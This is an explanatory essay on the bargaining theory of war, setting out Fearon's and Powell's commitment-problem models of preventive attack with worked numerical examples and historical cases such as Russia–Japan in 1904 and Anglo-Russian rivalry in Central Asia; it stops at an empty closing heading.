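# Preventive attack and the commitment problem between rising and declining powers

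## Why war is a puzzle for rational opponents

A preventive attack is one that a side makes now to stop an opponent from becoming stronger later. The side whose chance of winning a fight is shrinking is called the declining side, and its opponent is the rising side. According to one influential explanation, such attacks can happen without hatred or misjudgement on either side. The rising side cannot credibly promise to hold back once it has become stronger, so the declining side may do better to fight at once. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to fighting fails because one of them will have reason to break it and nobody can enforce it.

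The explanation belongs to the bargaining theory of war, which took shape in the mid-1990s. On the older view, as Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, describe it, states fight because they want territory, markets or status and expect victory to be worth its price, so a scholar who has found the motive has explained the war. Bargaining theorists accept that states have such motives but think they explain too little, since most pairs of states with real quarrels never fight. Lake and Wan judge that the newer view has won, and point to its place in widely used textbooks. (The one they cite is partly Lake's own work, so this is an insider's verdict.)

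### A deal worth more than a fight

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute something worth 1 in total, usually pictured as a pie. If they fight, A wins with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. Fighting destroys a fraction d of the pie, and the winner takes what is left. On average, war is worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. The political scientist Robert Powell uses this version of the model in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006).

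If p = 0.6 and d = 0.2, war is worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to A and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to B. These add up to 0.80 because the fighting destroys the other 0.20. A does better than war under any settlement that gives it more than 0.48. B does better under any that gives it more than 0.32, leaving A less than 0.68. Both sides therefore do better than war under any settlement that gives A between 0.48 and 0.68, and these settlements make up the bargaining range.

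The range is d wide whatever the balance of strength. If A's chance of winning were 0.9, the range would run from 0.72 to 0.92. A can insist on more when it is stronger, but its strength alone gives neither side a reason to fight.

Even if one side would gain from war compared with what it has today, that is not enough to explain why the two sides fight. Suppose A now holds only 0.30 of the pie. War is worth 0.48 to A, so it would gain by attacking, and on the older view that would explain the war. But B knows this too, and it can raise A's share to 0.48. B would then keep 0.52, whereas fighting would leave it with 0.32 on average. Conceding leaves B worse off than it is now, but better off than fighting by 0.20, the amount that war would have destroyed.

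In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why two sides that both know war will bring them losses don't agree beforehand on a division they both prefer to fighting. He showed that a range of such divisions exists under three mild assumptions. The first is that there is a true probability that one side would win, even if neither side knows it. The second is that neither side likes gambling, so a guaranteed half of the disputed good is at least as attractive to them as a coin toss for all of it. Fearon allowed that Hitler may have been an exception. The third assumption, which has caused more argument than the others, is that the good can be divided at any point.

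James Fearon found two explanations that hold up for why rational opponents go to war. The first is that a side may have private information about its own strength or resolve, which the other side cannot check, and reasons to misrepresent it. The second is the commitment problem.

### What each side hides

Suppose A believes it would win with probability 0.8, while B puts its own chance at 0.6. A then values war at 0.64 and B values it at 0.48. These values add up to 1.12, so no division of a pie of size 1 can satisfy both. A bargaining range still exists, but the two sides can't see it because of their mutual optimism.

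That explanation is incomplete. Both sides know that their true chances add up to 1, so each should doubt its own estimate. Fearon also relies on the game theorist John Harsanyi's principle that two fully rational people with the same information should arrive at the same probability. If they disagree, one must know something the other does not, and they could in principle share what they know, agree on the odds and settle.

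States do not simply tell each other how strong they are, because each wants a good settlement. A weak state gains by appearing strong, and a strong state with a clever war plan would lose the plan's advantage by describing it. Statements about resolve are unreliable for the same reason. If A set its demand according to what B announced, B would announce whatever drew the smallest demand, whether it was stubborn or timid, and A would learn nothing. Costly acts such as mobilising troops are more informative, because a state that does not mean to fight will hesitate to take them, but they are informative precisely because they create a real danger of war. Without reliable information, A has to gamble. A larger demand brings more if B gives in but makes B more likely to fight. Unless war is very costly to A, its best demand carries some risk of war.

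Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders, like most European observers, thought their army was almost certain to win. At the imperial council that decided on war, the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even if it attacked immediately. The two sides' estimates of their own chances added up to far more than 1. Japan had better grounds for its estimate, since its intelligence service had given it a clear picture of Russian weaknesses in Northeast Asia, and its leaders knew how a decade of reform and training had improved an army that outsiders had hardly seen fight. Through 1903 the two governments exchanged proposals over Korea and Manchuria, but Russia, believing it was overwhelmingly stronger, made no real compromise.

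Most historians of the case think Japan would have accepted a compromise, but it could not correct Russia's low estimate of its army. The Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts about the army's quality, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia prevent a Japanese victory.

The case fits well, but Fearon was unsure how common such cases are. If hidden strength often mattered, the records of crises should show leaders concluding that an opponent who refuses to back down must be stronger than they had thought, but he knew of no clear example. Leaders often revise their view of an opponent's will to fight, but apparently not their view of their own odds of winning. This suggests that disagreements about strength may come more from limits on reasoning than from secrets.

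Powell also questions whether the informational account can explain wars that continue after each side has learned what the other was hiding. By Fearon's later count, 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years. After a few years of fighting, the two sides generally know each other's tactics and determination well. The informational account also has trouble explaining Britain's behavior in 1939. In the standard models, a government that learned exactly what would satisfy Hitler would have conceded it. British leaders instead became less willing to give Hitler what he wanted as they became surer of what that was.

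### Deals that nobody enforces

Commitment problems can arise even when nobody hides anything. They depend on what scholars of international relations call anarchy, which means that no third party enforces agreements between states the way courts and police enforce a contract between two firms.

Kenneth Waltz, one of the founders of modern realist theory, argued in 1959 that wars occur because nothing prevents them. Fearon agreed but thought this explanation incomplete. The lack of a central authority, which realists call anarchy, explains why a state is able to attack, but not why it would do so when a deal would be less destructive. Anarchy causes war only in particular situations, where at least one side will have something to gain by breaking the deal. That incentive may prevent a settlement even when the sides understand each other's wishes perfectly.

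The distinction helps with a rival explanation, that some things cannot be divided. If the dispute is over a throne or a holy place, a share of 0.55 may mean nothing, and each side may prefer war to getting none of it. Fearon accepted the logic but doubted that it explains many wars. Most disputes involve several issues, and states can pay each other or make concessions elsewhere. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and in 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Rivals can also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families apparently have done with construction contracts. In the dispute over the Spanish throne that led to the Franco-Prussian War, no one seems to have proposed that the two candidates alternate, because this would have been unacceptable at home, though possible in principle.

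Powell went further and denied that indivisibility is a separate explanation for war. If p = 0.6 and d = 0.2, as before, but either A or B must have the whole pie, the two could hold a lottery that gives it to A with probability 0.6. The lottery is worth 0.60 to A and 0.40 to B, while a war with the same odds is worth only 0.48 and 0.32. Both sides therefore have a better option than war even when the pie can't be divided.

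If B loses the lottery, it has nothing, but an attack would still be worth 0.32 to it, so it has good reason to refuse to hand over the prize. Powell compares this with arbitration in a commercial dispute, which saves both parties the cost of a trial only if the loser cannot go to court anyway. On this reading, an indivisible issue is another commitment problem, and Fearon's two answers are the only two. The argument seems logically sound, but Lake and Wan still list indivisible issues as a third cause, while noting that many theorists are sceptical of it.

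### States that are not one person

This reasoning treats a state as a single rational actor that receives all the gains from a war and suffers all the losses. Fearon stated this assumption explicitly. He set aside cases where leaders enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses, though he thought such cases were very important in practice.

Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Political Bias and War*, model how leaders' bias can lead to war. They measure a leader's bias as the share of the spoils the leader would take, divided by the share of the country's wealth the leader has at risk. A ruler who owns a twentieth of the country and would take a tenth of any conquest has a bias of 2. If both leaders have a bias of 1 and treaties are enforceable, some payment from one country to the other will always avert war. If one or both leaders are biased enough, there may be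 no such payment, even though both know the odds and could sign a binding treaty. War can therefore occur in this model without private information or a commitment problem between the two states.

Politics inside a state can also create a commitment problem, as Powell shows with a model of a ruling faction that expects victory to keep it in office. Suppose, with the same pie as before, that whichever faction governs A keeps nine tenths of what the state has and leaves one tenth to its rivals. The present rulers have an even chance of holding on to power in peacetime and a 0.9 chance after a victorious war. They will then refuse any settlement that gives A less than about 0.79 of the pie, but B will concede at most 0.68, so there is a war. The rival faction would willingly promise the rulers a generous share after a change of government, but no one could hold it to the promise. A historian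 who looked only at the two states would find a bargaining range from 0.48 to 0.68 and be unable to explain the war. Anyone who attributes a particular war to a commitment problem between states therefore has to consider that the rulers of one state may have fought to stay in office.

### Preventive and preemptive attack

In everyday speech, people often confuse preventive and preemptive attacks. Levy's *Preventive War* defines preventive war as the use of military force to forestall an adverse shift in the distribution of power between two states. The opponent may have no plan to attack, and the attacker has some freedom to choose when to strike. A side makes a preemptive attack to strike first when it thinks its opponent is about to attack, and it may have only hours or days to decide.

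Preemption matters most when there is a large first-strike advantage, meaning that a side is much more likely to win if it attacks than if it is attacked. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers in a town without a sheriff. Both would rather live in peace than face each other in a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back, so neither can trust a truce.

Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it strikes first and 0.45 if B does. Striking first is then worth 0.60 of the pie to A and 0.44 to B. These add up to 1.04, more than the whole pie, so every division leaves at least one side with a reason to strike. Settlements that both prefer to war still exist, because they cannot both strike first, but none will hold without an enforcer. Fearon doubted that the advantage is often so large. European leaders in July 1914 had extreme views about the value of striking first,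 yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. He thought it more likely that a first-strike advantage narrows the range of settlements that will hold, and so makes other causes of war more dangerous.

Preventive motives seemed to James Fearon more common and more important than preemptive ones. He cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who judged that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In the usual account of those wars, a declining power sees a rival growing and attacks while it can. Like the argument from anarchy, this account doesn't explain why the two sides fail to reach a deal. The rising side does not want a war while it is still weak, and it could make concessions now and promise more for later. Since war would harm both sides, there should be a series of divisions over time that both prefer to fighting. An expected power shift,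 meaning a change over time in each side's chance of winning, therefore makes an attack rational only if something also prevents the rising side from satisfying the declining side with concessions.

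## Why a rising side cannot credibly promise restraint

The rising side cannot make concessions quickly enough to satisfy its opponent. It can hand over no more today than there is to divide today, so a large enough concession has to be spread over many periods. In the later periods, the rising side will be strong and will have no reason to keep conceding. The declining side can foresee this. Fearon modeled this problem in 1995, and Powell later recast it in a more general form.

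### A worked example

Suppose the two sides divide a pie of size 1 every period, forever. The discount factor, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much next period's payoff counts today. If δ = 0.9, next period's pie is worth 0.9 today, the one after it 0.81, and so on. Including the current pie, the series adds up to 1/(1 − δ), which is 10.

If the sides fight, the winner takes every pie from then on, but the war destroys a fraction d of each one. With d = 0.2, the winner's prize is worth 8. The rising side's chance of winning is p₁ = 0.3 in the first period and p₂ = 0.7 in every later period. Both sides know all these numbers.

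In the second period, the rising side is already strong and would get 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 on average by fighting. It will therefore reject any arrangement that gives it less, whatever it agreed to earlier. That leaves at most 10 − 5.6 = 4.4 for the declining side, or 0.44 of each pie.

In the first period, the rising side can hand over at most the whole pie, worth 1. For later periods, it can credibly promise at most the 4.4, which is worth 0.9 × 4.4 = 3.96 today because it starts one period late. Waiting is therefore worth at most 4.96 to the declining side. Attacking now is worth 0.7 × 8 = 5.6, so it attacks.

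The war leaves the rising side with 2.4 and the declining side with 5.6, a total of 8 out of a possible 10. If some outside power could hold the rising side to a share of 0.34 for good, the rising side would get 3.4 and the declining side 6.6, so each would be better off by 1. But from the second period on, the rising side could get the equivalent of 0.56 of each pie by fighting. It would therefore want to break a promise to accept 0.34, and the declining side knows this before the promise is made. *Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) reports that when people played a two-stage version of this game, there were fewer wars if the rising side could bind itself.

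To prevent the attack, the rising side would have to hand over 1.64 in the first period. It would be willing to do so, since it would still end up with 4.4 instead of 2.4, but there is only 1 to hand over. If it could borrow against its future share, it could prevent the attack, at least in theory.

If the power shift is smaller, so that the rising side's later chance of winning is only 0.5, it can get no more than 4 by fighting later and can credibly promise to leave the declining side 6. Waiting is then worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4 to the declining side, more than the 5.6 it would get by attacking now, so peace holds.

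### Who sets the later terms

The figure of 6.4 assumes that the declining side gets everything the two sides gain by avoiding a later war. This holds in Powell's 2006 version of the model because the declining side makes the offers. In Fearon's original model, the rising side makes a demand in each period, and the declining side can only accept it or fight. The rising side then demands as much as it can without provoking a war, which leaves the declining side with exactly what it would get from fighting later. If its chance of winning a later war is 0.5, it gets 4 instead of 6. Waiting is then worth only 4.6, so the declining side attacks after all.

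The table gives the declining side's payoffs for three sizes of shift, all starting from p₁ = 0.3.

| Rising side's later chance of winning | Declining side attacks now | Declining side waits and sets the later terms | Declining side waits and the rising side sets the later terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 5.6 | 7.48 | 5.68 |
| 0.5 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 4.6 |
| 0.7 | 5.6 | 4.96 | 3.16 |

Under either rule, a rise to 0.35 does not lead to war, but a rise to 0.7 does. Between about 0.36 and 0.61, peace depends on who gets the savings.

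Fearon's own formula differs in one more respect. He gives each side a one-off cost of fighting, where Powell has war destroy part of every pie. Let cB (a single symbol) stand for the declining side's cost. From the second period on, the rising side demands the share p₂ + cB(1 − δ), which is its chance of winning plus its opponent's cost of war spread over all the periods to come. In the first period the best it can do for its opponent is to demand nothing. The declining side compares attacking now with waiting on these terms, and attacks whenever

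δp₂ − p₁ > cB(1 − δ)².

The left side is the growth in the rising power's chance of winning, with the later chance discounted by one period. In the example it is 0.63 − 0.30 = 0.33. The right side is tiny when both powers care about the future. Even if war imposed a loss of 3 on the declining power, equal to three whole pies, the right side would be only 0.03.

The losses from war do little to deter the declining side, because it cannot escape them by waiting. Once the rising side is strong, it demands so much that peace is no better for its opponent than war would be. Keeping the peace now only delays the declining side's loss by one period.

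Liu and Wen (2021), in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, apply the same model to trade wars. They prove that, in their version, a peace that wastes nothing is possible if and only if the declining side's cost of war reaches a certain threshold. This condition is Fearon's inequality rearranged.

### Powell's general condition

Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, proved a condition that does not depend on who makes the offers. Let a₀ and b₀ be what the rising and declining sides can each secure by fighting now. Let a₁ be what the rising side can secure by fighting next period, and W the value of everything there is to divide from now on. Peace must break down if

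δa₁ − a₀ > W − (a₀ + b₀).

The left side is the power shift, measured as the increase in what the rising side can get by force. The right side is the surplus that peace saves. In the example, the shift is 0.9 × 5.6 − 2.4 = 2.64, and the surplus is 10 − 8 = 2. Adding up the two sides' claims shows the same problem. The declining side can secure 5.6 by fighting now, and the rising side can secure 5.6 next period, worth 5.04 today. These claims total 10.64, but only 10 is available.

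On any peaceful path, the rising side must receive at least what it could get by force in the next period. If that leaves the declining side with less than it can get by force today, the declining side will attack. When this is true of every peaceful path, none of them can be an equilibrium, meaning a pattern of play from which neither side gains by departing.

War is certain when the condition holds, but it can also happen when the condition fails. With a later chance of 0.5, for example, the condition fails because the shift is 1.2 and the surplus is 2, yet the declining side still attacks if the rising side can dictate the later terms.

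For very patient sides, with δ close to 1, Powell reduces the condition to

Δ(1 − d) > d,

where Δ = p₂ − p₁ is the rise in the rising side's chance of winning. The declining side gains Δ(1 − d) of each pie by fighting now and not later, and fighting destroys d. With d = 0.2, the chance of winning has to rise by more than 0.25. If war would destroy half of everything or more, no shift is large enough.

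With δ = 0.9 the rise has to exceed about 0.31, because a less patient side cares more about the whole pie it can have in the first period. With δ = 0.5, the declining side would wait even if the rising side were certain to win every later war. Patience therefore makes war more likely here, because a patient declining side gives more weight to the long period in which it will be weak. When two players face the same situation again and again, patience usually helps them cooperate, because each has more to lose from a future breakdown. Powell points out that his condition can never hold in such a game, since the players' strengths never change.

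The right side of Fearon's inequality approaches zero as δ approaches 1, so almost any shift in power would lead to war between very patient sides. This is partly because the rising side dictates terms, and partly because the one-time loss from war becomes negligible relative to an endless stream of benefits. Powell objects to this treatment of war's losses in a related model of Fearon's. He thinks it more natural to assume that war destroys a fraction of the benefits, so that the loss remains significant however patient the sides are.

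### Coups, rebellions and administrative rules

The general condition applies beyond military conflict, and Powell finds the same mechanism in several models of domestic politics. In one, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, a poor majority governs and a rich elite can mount a coup, which is worthwhile only during an economic slump. The majority would like to buy the elite off with low taxes, but it can't cut taxes below zero, and one period of zero taxes is not enough. Normal times will probably return in the next period, ending the threat of a coup and leaving the majority free to raise taxes again, so the elite strikes during the slump.

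Fearon's account of separatist civil wars has the same structure. A temporarily weak government would promise the rebels control of their region, but it will probably recover and take back what it gave, so the rebels fight while they have the chance. Fearon uses this argument to account for long civil wars, which private information explains poorly.

In the political scientist Rui de Figueiredo's model, a party that rarely wins office protects its policies with bureaucratic rules that its opponents cannot undo, even though the rules make the policies less effective. Its stronger rival might promise to leave the policies alone, but the weak party would seldom be able to punish it for breaking that promise. De Figueiredo found some evidence for this in American states, where fiscal conservatives were more likely to propose a line-item veto (a governor's power to strike single items from a budget)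 when their political position was weak. Powell considers the direct evidence for the mechanism strongest in this setting, which does not involve war.

### The peace that the declining side fears

In the worked example, the declining side attacks to avoid the peace that would follow the shift in power. In that peace it would keep at most 0.44 of each pie, or 0.24 if the rising side set the terms. It has no reason to expect a later attack, because war would still be costly after the shift and the rising side would take its larger share peacefully.

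Fearon's model contradicts what he describes as the standard account, in which a declining state attacks because it fears being attacked later. He illustrates this with the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have controlled enough oil to have great bargaining power over the oil-dependent United States, though it would not have invaded the country. According to an account he cites, Iraq's economic leverage was President Bush's chief concern at the first National Security Council meeting after the invasion of Kuwait.

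The historical record is messier than Fearon's claim that declining states attack to avoid an unwelcome peace. Levy lists three things that declining states fear: weaker bargaining leverage, growing demands, and a later war under worse circumstances. The first two are part of an unwelcome peace, but the third is not. Levy also notes that American leaders relied mainly on popular fear of Iraqi nuclear weapons when they argued publicly for the wars of 1991 and 2003. In a model where both sides know everything, no later war can follow a single shift in power. Real leaders cannot be sure of this, and may reasonably fear both an unwelcome peace and a later war.

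In Fearon's model, both sides correctly judge their relative strength and agree on how it is shifting. That agreement is part of the cause of war, since a declining side that failed to notice the shift would stay at peace. The historian Geoffrey Blainey, by contrast, had argued that wars begin when the two sides disagree about their relative strength.

The commitment problem can arise even when neither side is malicious. In many older accounts, states distrust each other because they are unsure of each other's motives, so better information could reassure them. In Fearon's model, both sides know each other's motives perfectly and want to avoid the losses of war, but the declining side still distrusts the promise of restraint because of the stronger position its opponent will later hold. For example, Fearon argues that one could predict higher oil prices from less competition among sellers,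 whatever Saddam Hussein intended.

The declining side also has a commitment problem. Fearon reasons that if it could bind itself to fight later rather than give in to larger demands, its bargaining power would not fall and it would not need to attack now. But the threat is not credible, because after the shift the declining side would accept any peace worth more to it than war, which in the example is worth only 2.4.

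Even a binding threat by the declining side would not always prevent war. Suppose the rising side's later chance of winning is 0.5, and the declining side pledges to fight unless it keeps 0.6 of each pie. The rising side gains nothing by refusing, because fighting would get it the equivalent of only 0.4. Waiting is then worth 6.4 to the declining side, and the pledge prevents war. If the later chance is 0.7, however, the rising side would fight rather than accept less than 0.56. The declining side can then keep at most 0.44, which makes waiting worth 4.96, and it still does better by attacking at once.

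### A motive that seldom suffices alone

Fearon doubted that this logic often causes war by itself. He concluded that German leaders' fear of growing Russian power in 1914 made them much more willing to risk war, in combination with other causes such as private information. He suspected that the same was true of other cases.

Levy can think of no war for which the preventive motive was sufficient. In some cases, such as Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956, it may have been necessary, but other conditions may have been necessary too. He therefore prefers to treat prevention as a motive or a strategy rather than a type of war. This is compatible with A. J. P. Taylor's claim that preventive wars were the rule among the great powers from 1848 to 1918, if Taylor was describing the attackers' motives and not all the causes of the wars.

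Some large power shifts pass without war. Levy's examples include the United States overtaking Britain at the end of the nineteenth century, and the American decisions not to use force to stop the Soviet Union, and later China, from acquiring nuclear weapons. A declining state can often look for allies, build up its own forces or revive its economy, but the simple model leaves these options out.

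Military strength may also shift too slowly for the commitment problem to cause war. An election can move power from one party to another overnight, but Powell finds it less clear how the balance between states could change so abruptly. He suspects that unequal economic growth produces shifts too small to cause war in this way, though he admits it is extremely hard to choose realistic numbers for such a simple model.

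## How the size, speed and source of a power shift matter

Powell's condition for war compares one period with the next, so he suspected that unequal economic growth is usually too slow to cause war. The political scientist Colin Krainin has shown that a slow shift can also cause war if it lasts long enough, and that the war may come only after a delay.

### Slow shifts that add up

Suppose the rising side's chance of winning goes up by 0.1 each period, from 0.3 to 0.7. Both sides are more patient than in the earlier example, with δ = 0.98, so all the pies together are worth 50. War destroys a fifth of each pie, so the winner gets 40.

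Attacking at once is worth 0.7 × 40 = 28 to the declining side. If the rise stopped after one step, waiting could be worth up to 34.3, so the declining side would have no need to fight. But the rise continues, and the most the rising side can offer is all of the first four pies. After that, it will insist on the 28 it could get by fighting. Waiting is then worth at most 24.2 to the declining side, so it attacks.

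If both sides are very patient, the threshold of 0.25 from the previous section applies to the whole rise, however many steps it takes. With δ = 0.9, the same rise need not lead to war, because later losses count for less. The length of a period is partly arbitrary. Counting in months instead of years makes each step smaller, but the two sides also discount the next period less. Whether the rise leads to war therefore depends on how far power shifts within the time that the declining side cares about.

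A delayed attack is easiest to see when the power shift is some way off. If the jump from 0.3 to 0.7 in the original example, with δ = 0.9, comes in period 5, the declining side does best to attack in period 4. Its odds of winning stay the same until then, and each peaceful period saves the fifth of the pie that a war would have destroyed. Several peaceful periods are therefore weak evidence that two rivals have solved their commitment problem.

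### Territory that is itself a source of power

In these examples, the rising side grows stronger for reasons unrelated to the bargaining. But sometimes the disputed thing is itself a source of strength. Powell's examples are Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938 and the Golan Heights, the high ground between Israel and Syria, in the 1967 war. A side that gives up such territory will be weaker when the next demand comes, so one might expect it to fight over the first.

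Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, found that states often have no reason to fight over territory that affects their future strength. In his model, one state proposes a division of territory in each period, and the other accepts it or fights. Each state's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held in the previous period. War never occurs if the states dislike risk or are neutral about it, the territory can be divided at any point, and a small change in territory changes the odds of winning only slightly. Under these conditions, the proposing state can always make a demand just small enough that its opponent would rather accept than fight.

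In the simplest version, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory. The rising state then takes an extra slice of c(1 − δ)² each period, where c is its opponent's cost of war. This amount is the right-hand side of Fearon's 1995 inequality, in which a larger shift led to war. Here the rising state chooses the size of the shift and stops at that limit. If c = 3 and δ = 0.9, the slice is 0.03, and a state that starts with half the territory loses all of it in 17 periods without a fight. If δ = 0.99, the slice is 0.0003 and the process takes more than 1,600 periods.

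The losing state survives if small gains in territory change the odds of winning a war only a little. Its concessions then lead to a stable division, because it becomes dissatisfied faster than it becomes weak. If small gains change the odds a great deal, the state that starts out behind loses everything or nearly everything. Fearon shows that this pattern hardly depends on who makes the offers.

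Peace can break down where handing over a piece of land makes the odds of winning a war jump, for instance at a river or a mountain pass. The declining side may be willing to give up the land in front of the pass but not the pass itself. In Fearon's model, a jump of any size can cause war if the sides are patient enough, though this again depends on his assumption that war has a one-off cost. If war instead destroys a fraction d of every pie, Powell finds that a jump has to reach d/(1 − d) to make war certain. With d = 0.2, the threshold is 0.25, and he doubts that jumps of this size are common. But a smaller jump can still cause war if the rising side also dictates the terms, since the declining side then has nothing to cushion its loss. It is hard to say whether the Golan Heights met either test in 1967, because that would require estimating each side's odds with and without them.

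### Why the rising side does not limit its own growth

A rising side whose growth would provoke an attack could choose to grow less. In the worked example, where its chance of winning was due to rise from 0.3 to 0.7, an immediate war gave it 2.4. If it gave up enough weapons to hold its later chance to 0.35, the declining side would prefer to wait, even with the rising side setting the later terms, and the rising side would get 4.32.

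Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, proves that this solution works in general. He adds military capabilities to a two-period version of the model, so that each offer divides both the territory and the weapons that will determine the outcome of the next war. War then never occurs in equilibrium, however large or fast the shift would have been. The rising side doesn't have to promise future restraint, because it gives up in advance the weapons that would have made it strong.

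Chadefaux argues that states have often limited shifts in power to avoid war. In the eighteenth century, the French minister Choiseul kept France's fleet at two thirds the size of Britain's to avoid provoking a preventive attack. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the United States, whose navy was growing fast, agreed to limits that required it to scrap 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. States have also compensated each other for growth they did not prevent. After Russia's victories over Turkey alarmed Austria, the partition of Poland in 1772 gave Austria Polish territory to restore the balance. In 1951, France and West Germany put their coal and steel industries under a common authority, which could give early warning if either began to prepare for war.

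These cases show that states bargain over power, but it is harder to show that they would otherwise have fought. An adviser to President Wilson wrote in 1919 that Anglo-American relations were starting to resemble those between Britain and Germany before the First World War, but a war between Britain and the United States was far from certain. Chadefaux also points out that successes may be hard to see, since a state that expects its growth to cause trouble may quietly decide not to grow.

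Chadefaux gives several reasons why such bargains can fail:

- **Some capabilities are hard to hand over or divide.** A state can't transfer its army's morale or training, and a first nuclear weapon changes the odds all at once. Chadefaux thinks intangible strengths are a smaller obstacle than they appear, because they count for little without material ones.
- **Wealth is also power.** A state that scraps its tanks can build more later if its economy keeps growing, and China, for example, might refuse to slow its growth just to reassure its neighbours. When the two sides can bargain only over things that are both valuable and a source of strength, the model is close to Fearon's. Chadefaux shows that Fearon's peaceful result then depends on both sides being equally patient. An impatient rising side may refuse the large concession today that a patient declining side needs to make up for its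 later weakness.
- **There are other rivals.** If a state disarms to satisfy one neighbour, it is weaker against all the others, and a war with the first may cost it less. Chadefaux's model of this leaves out alliances, which might change the result.
- **Leaders answer to people at home and don't stay in office forever.** In 1930, Japan's prime minister Hamaguchi was the target of an assassination attempt after signing a naval agreement that the army and much of the right regarded as treason. A successor may also drop the agreement.

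The second reason seems the most serious for long rivalries. The proof covers only two periods, so it has no later period in which the rising side could rebuild a weapon it gave up in the first. In a longer rivalry, the rising side would also have to promise not to rebuild, and that promise has the same weakness as the original one. Hidden arming is another difficulty and needs a separate model.

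### When every step of arming is costly

A rising side usually has to spend resources to grow stronger, and this expense can itself become a reason for war. Suppose the declining side starts with a 0.7 chance of winning, and the rising side can reduce this to zero in twelve equal rounds of arming. Each round costs the rising side a third of a pie. War costs each side a tenth of a pie in every period from then on, for a discounted total of 2 pies across both sides when δ = 0.9.

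Here the length of the shift causes the war, since no single round shifts power enough to do so. If the sides stay at peace, the rising side expects to keep paying for arms, whereas after a war it could spend that money on something else. To keep the peace with the smallest possible concessions, the declining side has to compensate it with 0.3 each period. With eleven more rounds to come after the first, this compensation adds up to about 2.06, slightly more than the war would waste, so the declining side attacks. With only ten, it would keep making concessions.

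Powell describes a related problem, in which a state compares the cost of a war with the cost of deterring its opponent indefinitely. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that he worried the endless expense of deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. He thought the government might then have to consider starting a war at the most favorable moment.

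The two sides can avoid both kinds of waste with a grand bargain. The declining side offers the rising side a larger share than it currently has to, and repeats the offer every period as long as the rising side stops arming. If the rising side resumes arming, the declining side attacks. In the example, such a bargain can hold if it leaves the declining side between 0.60 and 0.775 of each pie.

The declining side's threat to attack if the rising side arms is credible only because many rounds of arming are still to come. If one round completed the shift, the declining side would have no reason to attack afterwards, because there would be no further shift to prevent. It also can't safely cut its offer, because the rising side would then resume arming and war would follow.

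A grand bargain can therefore hold only when the declining side would otherwise be ready to fight. This may help explain why fast-growing powers so often rise without a war, but it also makes the theory harder to test, since the same conditions allow both war and a peaceful bargain. Growth that the rising side does not choose can also break the bargain. In the example, the bargain most generous to the declining side holds only if such growth shifts the odds by no more than 0.175 in total.

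### Britain and Russia in Central Asia, 1869–1907

As Russia expanded through Central Asia in the second half of the nineteenth century, British leaders feared for India. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, they thought that even a small Russian force might bring down British rule, though they did not expect a full invasion. Britain made limited concessions in 1873, 1885 and 1895, each over a particular dispute. In 1885, for example, Russian troops defeated an Afghan force at Panjdeh. Britain had committed itself to defending Afghanistan, but it let Russia keep Panjdeh and bargained hard over a nearby pass. The agreement put no limits on Russian troops or railways, and Russia went on expanding.

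Around 1900, new Russian railways changed British expectations. A line reached Tashkent in 1898, and Russia planned to extend it to the Afghan border, which would have let it send far larger armies there. In 1902 Edward Grey, the future foreign secretary, said Britain could resist Russia everywhere in Asia at a serious risk of war, settle all its Asian disputes with Russia together, or keep conceding piece by piece, which he called intolerable. Members of the government were divided between war and a general settlement. When the Russian fleet fired on British fishing boats at Dogger Bank in October 1904, several ministers wanted to fight.

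The 1907 settlement covered Persia, Afghanistan and Tibet. Russia agreed not to build railways in Britain's sphere of influence or seek a port on the Indian Ocean. It later abandoned the railway line to the Afghan border, which had worried the British most, and made no further significant demands in the region.

This sequence fits the theory well, but Japan's defeat of Russia in 1905 or Britain's growing rivalry with Germany might also explain it. However, British officials still feared a Russian attack on India after 1905, and Germany rarely came up in the negotiations. The evidence that the threat of war would hold Russia to the agreement is more mixed. Russia's foreign minister told the British that any Russian action in Afghanistan would be an act of war. But Grey expected Russia to keep the agreement because relations would be good, and the British ambassador thought that breaking it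 would not be in Russia's interest. The agreement was also not tested for long, because the new Soviet government renounced the tsar's treaties in 1918.

### How the fighting ends

In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the commitment problem explains how wars begin but not how they end. In most models a war continues until one side has destroyed the other, but 67 of the 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991 ended without total victory. If the commitment problem remains when the sides make peace, it is hard to see how it could have caused the war.

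In their own model, a war consists of separate battles, and the sides can negotiate before each one. A side that attacks while its opponent is holding back is more likely to win the battle, so peace will last only if both sides expect a surprise attack to bring a long and costly war. But each side knows that the other would settle at the first opportunity, which makes the threat of a long war hard to believe. Fighting solves this problem by destroying resources. With less left to win, the gain from a surprise attack shrinks until the threat of a few more battles is enough to deter it.

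In one of their examples, two equal sides have 30 units each and dispute a prize worth 12. Each battle costs each side 1 unit and has a 0.18 chance of making one of them collapse. They make peace after twelve battles. Splitting the prize evenly then leaves each side with 24 units, less than the 30 it would have kept by giving up the prize at the start, if that had ended the dispute.

The answer is coherent, but the example doesn't match the historical record closely. The chance that both sides survive twelve such battles is only about 9 per cent, so most of these wars would end in collapse, not a settlement, though different numbers would give a different result. It is also less clear that the answer works when the commitment problem comes from economic growth rather than the advantage of surprise. A war that leaves both sides poorer may not stop one of them from growing faster afterwards.

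## Hidden build-ups and attacks on mere suspicion

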